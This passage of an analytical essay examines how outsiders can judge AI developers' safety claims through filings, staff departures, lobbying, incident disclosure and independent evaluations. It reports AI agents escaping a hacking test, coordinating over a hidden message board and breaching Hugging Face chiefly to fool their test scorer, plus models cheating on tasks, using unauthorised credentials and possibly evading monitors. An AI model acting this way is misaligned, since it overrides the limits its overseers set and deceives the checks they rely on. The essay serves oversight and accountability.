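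The two statements about danger are compatible, since something can be possible but very unlikely, and Anthropic's models had improved between February and October. But unlike the bare warning, the risk report gives an argument that outsiders can test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already maxed out most of the relevant tests.

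The spending plan in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) shows how much revenue Anthropic will need, but not how much of the compute will go to safety.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, but he was comparing the filing with those of ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Five days before the filing, Amodei had answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of commercial sacrifices. A company has reason to stress such sacrifices to safety advocates and play them down to investors, so their size matters more than how much the company emphasizes them.

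The filing is particularly useful on who controls the company, because vague wording on that subject could bring lawsuits. According to its cover, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect most of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz concluded from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which matters to anyone who counts it as a safeguard.

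### Who leaves and who speaks

Employees know things that no filing contains, but outsiders hear from only some employees. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, and reported that about half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left within months. Ordinary turnover would rarely produce so many departures. But the departures were not independent of one another, because people often follow a respected leader out or leave when their team closes.

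Critics may also be more likely than satisfied colleagues to leave, and to speak when they do. Other former employees may have wanted to speak but been afraid to. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the vested shares of anyone who criticised the company, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork.

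A clause like this can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of worried leavers would speak out without the clause but only 10% would with it, and that unworried leavers always stay silent. Without the clause, an unworried leaver is five times as likely to stay silent as a worried one. With it, an unworried leaver is only 1.1 times as likely to, so silence offers almost no reassurance. Criticism deserves more weight when the person making it risked their shares to speak.

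Resignations at Anthropic are also hard to interpret as evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI noted that Coxon resigned shortly before the expected share sale, and quoted Coxon as insisting that it was "not a marketing stunt".

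Amodei said in an interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Coxon is the better authority on why he resigned, though this doesn't settle whether he was right about the company. A company that hires people because they worry about AI may see more dramatic resignations than one that avoids hiring them.

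Whistleblowers who use official channels are even harder to count. California's law protects reports to officials and superiors, so the public may never see the most serious ones.

Team closures and job advertisements are weaker evidence than they look. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed its six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The team was supposed to turn safety principles into daily practice. OpenAI lost its members' work on this if they moved to products, but only the team's name and perhaps its manager if they continued the work in other departments.

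OpenAI also advertised for a "head of preparedness" at $550,000 a year, according to Fortune. The salary is trivial for a company of its size, and any developer could place the same advertisement for publicity. Outsiders could learn more from how long the job stayed unfilled and whether the person hired could stop a launch.

### The draft bill that leaked

A company's lobbying can show which rules it is willing to accept. Public support for a bill can commit a company to little, especially if the bill is unlikely to pass. Federal lobbying reports list bills and spending but not the changes a company asked for, so a private draft of those changes is unusually good evidence.

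On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, Stanciuc reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Mowshowitz called it a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

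Anthropic had publicly argued for stronger rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that the company had supported state transparency laws, but said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments needed a larger role. A power to block models, even a narrow one, fits that position, but overriding the state laws does so only if the federal rules are at least as strong.

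Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Loose wording is plausible in an early draft, and a careful company might offer to override state laws to win votes for a national standard. But a company that wanted weaker rules would probably have given the same answer once the draft leaked, so the promise is weak evidence of good faith. The rewritten bill will be better evidence, because readers can check which of the duties already imposed by California, New York and Illinois it would remove and what it would put in their place.

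The leak also makes comparisons unfair. Anthropic's rivals may have circulated weaker drafts that nobody leaked.

### Two proxies worth tracking

The first is safety's share of research compute, with a fixed definition:

safety share = compute used for narrow safety research / all research compute

Projects that also improve capabilities should count only in the bottom half, so that companies can't raise their scores by relabelling them. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. In either case, someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

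This measure fails if a company can run capabilities research on outside chips that its logs don't cover. Dean and Larsen think determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole 4% in their example. The measure would then detect a large shift in priorities but not a small one. It can also mislead when safety researchers find methods that need less compute, because their share may fall while they get more done. Companies are more likely to report honestly if the figure appears in a securities filing, where a false number could bring a lawsuit.

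The second proxy compares departures within the same company:

relative departure rate = share of safety researchers who left in a year / share of other researchers who left

Outsiders can compare how often safety researchers and other researchers leave a company by tracking the people named on its research papers and system cards. Comparing colleagues removes the effect of company-wide causes, such as a falling share price, and departures are visible even when gagging clauses stop people from discussing them. Suppose 8 of 25 safety researchers (32%) leave, compared with 15% of other researchers. Safety researchers are then leaving at about 2.1 times the rate of the others. If each safety researcher independently had a 15% chance of leaving, eight or more would leave only about 3% of the time. Five or more would leave about 32% of the time, so five departures would be weak evidence of a difference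 between the groups.

A high departure rate in a very small team may be due to chance. The rate also doesn't count people who stay but move to product work, or staff who are never named on a paper. And a company with an excellent safety team may lose more people because its rivals want to hire them.

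## Incidents and how they come to light

Outsiders can count departures, but they have no full list of incidents, which are events where a model, its safeguards or the developer's security fails in a way that could do harm. An incident enters the public record in four steps:

1. It happens.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone who noticed it reports it to a person who can act or to an authority.
4. The public hears about it.

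Each step is a filter. Careless work often causes no incident at all, at least for a while. Of the incidents that do happen, some go unnoticed, some of the rest go unreported, and some reports stay confidential. The number outsiders see is

public incidents = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those made public

Suppose developer A has 10 incidents in a year, notices 8 and reports all 8. Developer B has 30, notices 6 and reports all 6. If every report becomes public, B looks safer, although it had three times as many incidents and missed 24 of them.

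Counting reports can also penalise improvement. If B installs better monitoring, it might cut its incidents from 30 to 20 and notice 60% of those 20. It would then report 12, up from 6 the year before.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's own monitoring had caught the intrusion, and the company had told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

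OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity there on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they asked Hugging Face about these on 20 July, it said it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

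OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. It explained that the models had been taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards off, and had escaped the test environment. It also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the agents had apparently been on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

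OpenAI's admission on 21 July is weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already published its notice and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway.

The public learned the rest in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The unnamed second model was a research prototype, never meant for release. |
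| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since May. |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June. The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. |
| 26 August | Outside investigators | About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. |

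Not every correction made the incident look worse. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face quietly changed its account in late July to make clear that the agents had not compromised the cloud company Modal. They had entered through a Modal customer's unsecured application.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

The August documents show that people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

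On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents crashed the software repository they were using as a message board. Staff rebuilt the repository and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders handling the incident didn't understand why the message board mattered, although other staff had already seen it. OpenAI's problem was therefore partly in the third step, because what some employees knew didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

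OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, has the same sentence with "could have" instead, which implies that a better outcome was possible but not that OpenAI made a mistake.

OpenAI also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds, and that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. Few outsiders could have discovered either fact, so these admissions deserve more credit than the one on 21 July. They deserve less credit than they otherwise would, however, because OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would find much of this themselves. Alabama's attorney general had just sent it a subpoena, and other states had told it to preserve documents.

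OpenAI added that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this is weak evidence about how well the July version would have worked.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that wasn't public. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

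The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and how the behaviour had arisen in training. These questions bear most directly on whether OpenAI was careful, so the investigation is much better evidence about what the agents did than about the company.

The case also shows how a selected sample can mislead even expert readers. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they got 1,196, found by searching for any agent that had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. To test how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded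 that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

With the fuller data, they concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents could already produce the answers. OpenAI's post of the same day still listed looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack. Both are cheating, but an agent that tries to deceive its scorer is more worrying than one that only copies an answer.

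The three investigators could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company chose the investigators and decided what they would see. They acknowledged there might be good reasons for the limits, since the task was huge and the time short. Even so, an outsider should trust the findings most on the questions OpenAI allowed the investigators to ask.

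OpenAI's report left gaps too. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. It also had less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account, which included lines of code. Wijk and colleagues partly filled the first gap by reporting that the instructions had clearly limited agents to one intended way to solve each task. OpenAI may have had security reasons to leave out code, but withholding the prompt for a published test is harder to justify.

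### What the system card had said

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* stated that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Two days later, the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In August, OpenAI's technical report concluded that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

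The two statements are compatible. Most of the attacking agents used the unreleased model, hundreds of agents cooperated, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. Only about 5% of the agents ran on Sol, though some of these reproduced an exploit and copied private data into a public dataset. The card also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. But a customer who read that sentence on 9 July would have been badly prepared for the news two weeks later.

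The card was more useful on behaviour. It reported that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor did, such as by using credentials nobody had authorised it to use. OpenAI added that the absolute rates were low, but a low rate is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July. If one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, a company with 30,000 agents should expect three to do so, and the others can then join.

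The card's largest limitation was that it covered the models OpenAI was selling, not the internal model that did most of the damage. Readers can't use a released model's system card to judge the risk from a stronger model the company is still testing.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed a serious failure of its own on 14 August, in a risk report that covered the period to mid-July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious chats for review.

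Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers.
- 62 came from elsewhere.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

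The 378 transcripts are the weak point. Anthropic itself wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job testing for dangerous answers at one of its vendors. That person's chats would have looked like part of an exercise. If five of the 378 transcripts were malicious, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about 66% of the time.

### Whether candour should raise trust

The fault and Anthropic's disclosure of it are separate pieces of evidence. A reader could see carelessness in how long the filters were off and still see honesty in Anthropic's decision to tell everyone. The table gives invented probabilities for each.

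| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a gap like this | 20% | 50% |
| Finds the gap, if it has one | 80% | 30% |
| Publishes it, if it finds one | 70% | 20% |
| All three | 11.2% | 3% |

The gap alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 (20%/50%), so it counts against the developer. But outsiders learned of the gap because the developer found and published it, and the ratio for the gap, its discovery and its publication together is about 3.7. On these numbers, the disclosure should raise a reader's trust.

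The result depends on how freely the developer chose to publish. If a law made every developer publish each gap it found, the ratio would fall to 16%/15%, or about 1.07. Anthropic may have felt some pressure to publish, since California penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the company was ten weeks from filing to sell shares. Still, nobody outside the company had reported the missing filters, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable. The rivals might have no such gap, might not have looked for one, or might have found one and kept quiet.

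Disclosing a fault doesn't fix it, and an outsider could reasonably trust Anthropic's reports more after this but its safeguards less. The company's previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic has now raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

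In the same risk report, Anthropic described another failure, which it learned about from an outside tip in April. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic stopped them within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks. The fast response is evidence of competent staff, but monitoring appears to have been weak, since Anthropic needed a tip to discover the problem.

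Companies can also choose which failures to be candid about. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described unexpected failures during internal use of a persistent model. OpenAI had paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A failure that a company has fixed reflects well on it, so the company risks little by publishing it. Anthropic redacted a less convenient incident in full from its August report. It had asked an instance of Claude to review the draft, and published Claude's criticism that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

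### A break-in with two interested witnesses

Outsiders sometimes disclose incidents, and they have interests too. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations.

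Cathedral gains customers if the break-in looks dramatic, while Anthropic was about to sell shares and had reason to make it look small. Both agree that the agents got in and saw information they should not have seen, so those facts are the most reliable. Anthropic's admission about customer details is especially credible because it could upset those customers. Its statement that the model weights were safe is plausible but self-serving, and an outsider would need access logs or an independent investigator to confirm it.

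Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Even if Cathedral did break the rules, the flaw was real, and a criminal would not have followed them either.

The most useful fact for judging how careful Anthropic was would be whether its staff noticed the agents before Cathedral told them. A company can watch for intruders even though it can't prevent every flaw in the software it buys.

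### When an absence of incidents is evidence

A developer with no public incidents may be careful, lucky, blind or secretive. Its clean record is evidence of care only if outsiders would probably have heard about an incident. If incidents happen independently of one another, the probability of a clean year is

P(no public incidents) = e<sup>−*nv*</sup>

where *n* is the average number of incidents a year and *v* is the share that become public. Suppose careful developers average one incident a year and careless ones four.

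| Share of incidents that become public | Clean year if careful | Clean year if careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both | 37% | 2% | 20 |
| 10% for both | 90% | 67% | 1.35 |
| 80% if careful, 10% if careless | 45% | 67% | 0.67 |

A year with no publicly known incidents is excellent evidence of a developer's care if all incidents become public, but almost worthless as evidence if few do. If careful developers also notice and publish a much larger share of their incidents than careless ones, such a year counts slightly against a developer.

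A lack of public reports is better evidence that models haven't attacked other companies than that they haven't faked research results inside their own developers. A company that is attacked may notice and publish, as Hugging Face did, but faked results may have no outside victim. Anthropic's contractor platforms had neither filters nor logging for eleven months, so a lack of misuse reports from that period is not evidence that no misuse occurred.

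Incidents that a developer catches can be mildly reassuring, because they show that its monitoring works. OpenAI had shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour. In its 26 June evaluation of the model, METR (2026) called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", since OpenAI would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

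The argument was sound where OpenAI was monitoring. The incidents had come from its extensive monitoring of models in internal use, but its reasoning monitors did not cover the hacking tests. On the day METR published, agents in one of those tests took over the software repository. The next day, staff saw an alert and let the test continue. METR had warned that outsiders could not validate OpenAI's monitoring without deep access to its internal systems. It had also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though it said their review had not changed its conclusions.

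### Why incident databases are poor scorecards

Researchers often use public databases to count incidents. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mostly news stories, which editors review, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to gather news articles. An incident is therefore unlikely to appear in either unless it interests a journalist. If a famous company's chatbot insults a customer, the incident has a good chance of appearing, but a contained security failure at a little-known developer has almost none. The databases can also easily miss incidents reported in languages that their editors or software handle poorly.

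Popular models will produce more incidents simply because more people use them. To compare developers fairly, a researcher would have to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as the number of users or hours of agent work, but companies seldom publish these figures in a comparable form.

Trends in incident databases are unreliable too. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A database would show a surge in such incidents in the summer of 2026. Models may have become more dangerous, but companies may also have started searching their logs or found it easier to admit incidents after a rival had. OpenAI's September disclosure of six incidents would also produce a jump in any database that dates incidents by their news coverage rather than by when they happened.

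The September disclosure came with reporting deadlines. Deadlines help with the third filter because they limit how long a company can wait to report an incident. They don't help with incidents that nobody notices, and a company can postpone the deadline by putting off a formal finding, unless the rules prevent this, as New York's do.

Databases are still good for showing what kinds of failure are possible and for setting a minimum count. They can also help an outsider find individual incidents to examine more closely.

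### Three proxies that survive the filters

Since the number of incidents depends so much on who is looking, outsiders can learn more from how each known incident came to light.

**Who noticed it.** A developer with good monitoring should usually notice its own incidents before a victim, journalist or researcher does. Outsiders can use the incidents they discover independently to estimate what share a developer notices:

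estimated share noticed = outsider-discovered incidents the developer already knew about / all outsider-discovered incidents

If outsiders discover ten of developer B's incidents and B already knew about two of them, B probably notices about 20% of its incidents. Dividing its 6 reported incidents by 0.2 gives an estimate of 30, which matches the true number. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and incidents that outsiders discover may not be typical. An auditor could get a better figure by staging harmless incidents and counting how many the developer catches.

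The time to disclosure is more informative as two numbers: the days from the start of an incident until the developer notices it, and the days from then until the public hears about it. OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and one day to say so, so it was much worse at detecting the incident than at disclosing it. A developer can shorten the second number by choosing a late date of discovery. Outsiders should therefore start the second count at the first alert or staff observation of the problem, even if nobody understood it at the time.

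**Later corrections of scope.** Early accounts of a break-in are often incomplete, so a correction doesn't by itself reflect badly on a company, and one that never corrects anything may have stopped investigating. Corrections count against a developer when outsiders force them or when the first account was more confident than the evidence allowed. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary, which makes the later widening of scope easier to excuse.

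| Failure | Who noticed first | Time until the developer noticed | Time from then until the public heard | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 9 days | 1 day | Scope widened several times |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages | OpenAI staff | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks | Missed warnings added three weeks later |
| Anthropic's contractor filters are off | Apparently Anthropic | About 11 months | About 4 months | February risk estimate raised |
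| Contractors get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models | An outside source | Several weeks | About 4 months | None known |

These measures are harder to game than a count, because a developer can't improve its scores just by reporting less. A developer that hides an incident scores badly on all three if an outsider later exposes it. The measures still cover only incidents that became public, so a developer that hides its failures successfully will have no entries in the table.

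## What evaluators with inside access found

An evaluator working inside a company can look for failures the company hasn't published. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of several checks on Anthropic's risk reports that drew on unpublished material. In early 2026, METR examined four companies at once. These reviews come closest to comparing what a developer tells the public with what it knows privately.

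### The terms of each review

"Independent evaluators agreed with the company" can mean that they read one document or spent months in its offices. An *audit card*, a short record published with an evaluation, removes this ambiguity by stating who the evaluators were, who paid them, what they could examine and for how long, and whether the company could change or block their report.

The table works as an audit card for four of METR's 2026 reviews. It draws on METR's own accounts and, for November, on Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

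| | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Four companies' internal agents (May) | Misalignment at Anthropic (October) | Research speed at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full risk report, other documents, written answers | Best internal models with their raw reasoning, unpublished information | Full internal risk report only | Unpublished data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
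| Time | 3 weeks | Covered 16 February to 16 March | "Relatively lightweight" | 11 weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Power to stop publication | Yes | No, but a company could leave silently | Yes | METR controlled its conclusions |
| Power to redact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, anything non-public |
| What the company removed | A detail in one minor point | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

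METR took no payment for the November work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) describes METR's general policy as refusing cash from AI companies but accepting tokens for research.

The October review drew only on the internal risk report, so it contained few secrets, and its lack of redactions doesn't show that it was the most open of the four. The November assessment drew on far more private information, and Anthropic removed far more from it.

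### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with all the reasoning behind it. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

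METR's first big objection concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. If the model recognised them as tests, its good behaviour would reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. However, it had not used identical methods to look for cheating in the two models.

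The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first given a more alarming answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant before counting them with the rest.

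Going back only to people with alarming answers corrects mistakes in one direction. If some staff had misread the question and given a falsely reassuring answer, nobody would have asked them about it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found two more faults once Anthropic had shared the questions and summaries of the follow-ups:

- One of the five never directly answered the question again, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.
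- The most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced a unanimous result.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It still judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

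Anthropic also privately admitted to METR that one experiment, which tested whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

METR marked some of its objections as resolved by correspondence, so readers know that it had a concern but can't see the explanation that settled it. It also published two versions of its review, because Anthropic revised the risk report in response to the first. The second version dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended reading the first, which covers the risk report as Anthropic originally wrote it. A reader who saw only the second would learn how well Anthropic responds to criticism, but much less about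 how carefully it works before anyone criticises it.

METR could also check whether a company's reasons for redacting are true, which ordinary readers have to take on trust. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public risk report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. Overall, METR thought the redactions were fair, and they had little influence on its conclusions.

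The reassurance METR took from weeks without a major incident has since weakened. In January 2026, before METR started its review, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that Anthropic found out only in August. The discovery doesn't contradict METR, which was writing about public use of the model, but in March neither METR nor Anthropic knew how much the record of incidents left out.

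### A review that companies could leave silently

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment*, a group of AI agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

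None of the four companies could veto this finding, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But a company could leave the project at any point until it approved the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not have told the public that it had left. Because METR first wrote each company a private report, a company could read METR's assessment before deciding whether to stay.

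If companies can leave an evaluation project without saying so publicly, the problem is the same as when a developer publishes only the tests it passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all careful companies and half of all careless ones join. Of those that join, 10% of the careful companies and 50% of the careless ones get an alarming private report, and all of these leave.

If METR announced who had left, a reader who started at even odds would put the chance that a departing company was careful at 17%, because a careful company is one-fifth as likely to leave as a careless one. When companies can leave silently, the reader sees only that a company isn't in the report. That is true of 55% of careful companies and 75% of careless ones, so the reader's estimate falls only to 42%. The reader can't tell companies that left from companies that never joined, much as firms that hide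 evidence in Dye's model can't be told apart from firms that have none.

The option to withdraw can affect a report even if no company uses it, because an evaluator who wants companies to stay has a reason to be gentle. METR acknowledged that it had set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It had also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter under its summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

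The main finding still deserves weight, because METR published it even though it was unwelcome to all four companies. But it doesn't show which of them is the most careful.

### Misalignment in the August risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument combined several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

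Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

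A careless company with the same models would also have posed a low risk, so an outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic is careful should give this agreement little weight and the criticism of its methods much more. The reassurance will also stop holding as the models improve, unless the safeguards and the alignment evidence improve too.

The review found one direct difference between the public and private accounts. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But it could have withheld the details and still told readers that the full evidence was less favourable.

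Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut parts of it but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. This is mild evidence of good faith, because a company that cared only about its image could have blocked an embarrassing document. Anthropic also let the review appear six days before filing to sell shares, when bad publicity could be especially damaging.

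### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which models improve. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader would conclude that the company was below the threshold, and could easily suppose it was well below.

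METR read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the factor in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

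The public wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than usual because the estimate was close to the threshold. If the private text meant something like a 35% chance of being over the threshold, few readers would have guessed that from "not yet". Protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for the omission, since a rival could learn hardly anything useful from the words "but possibly more".

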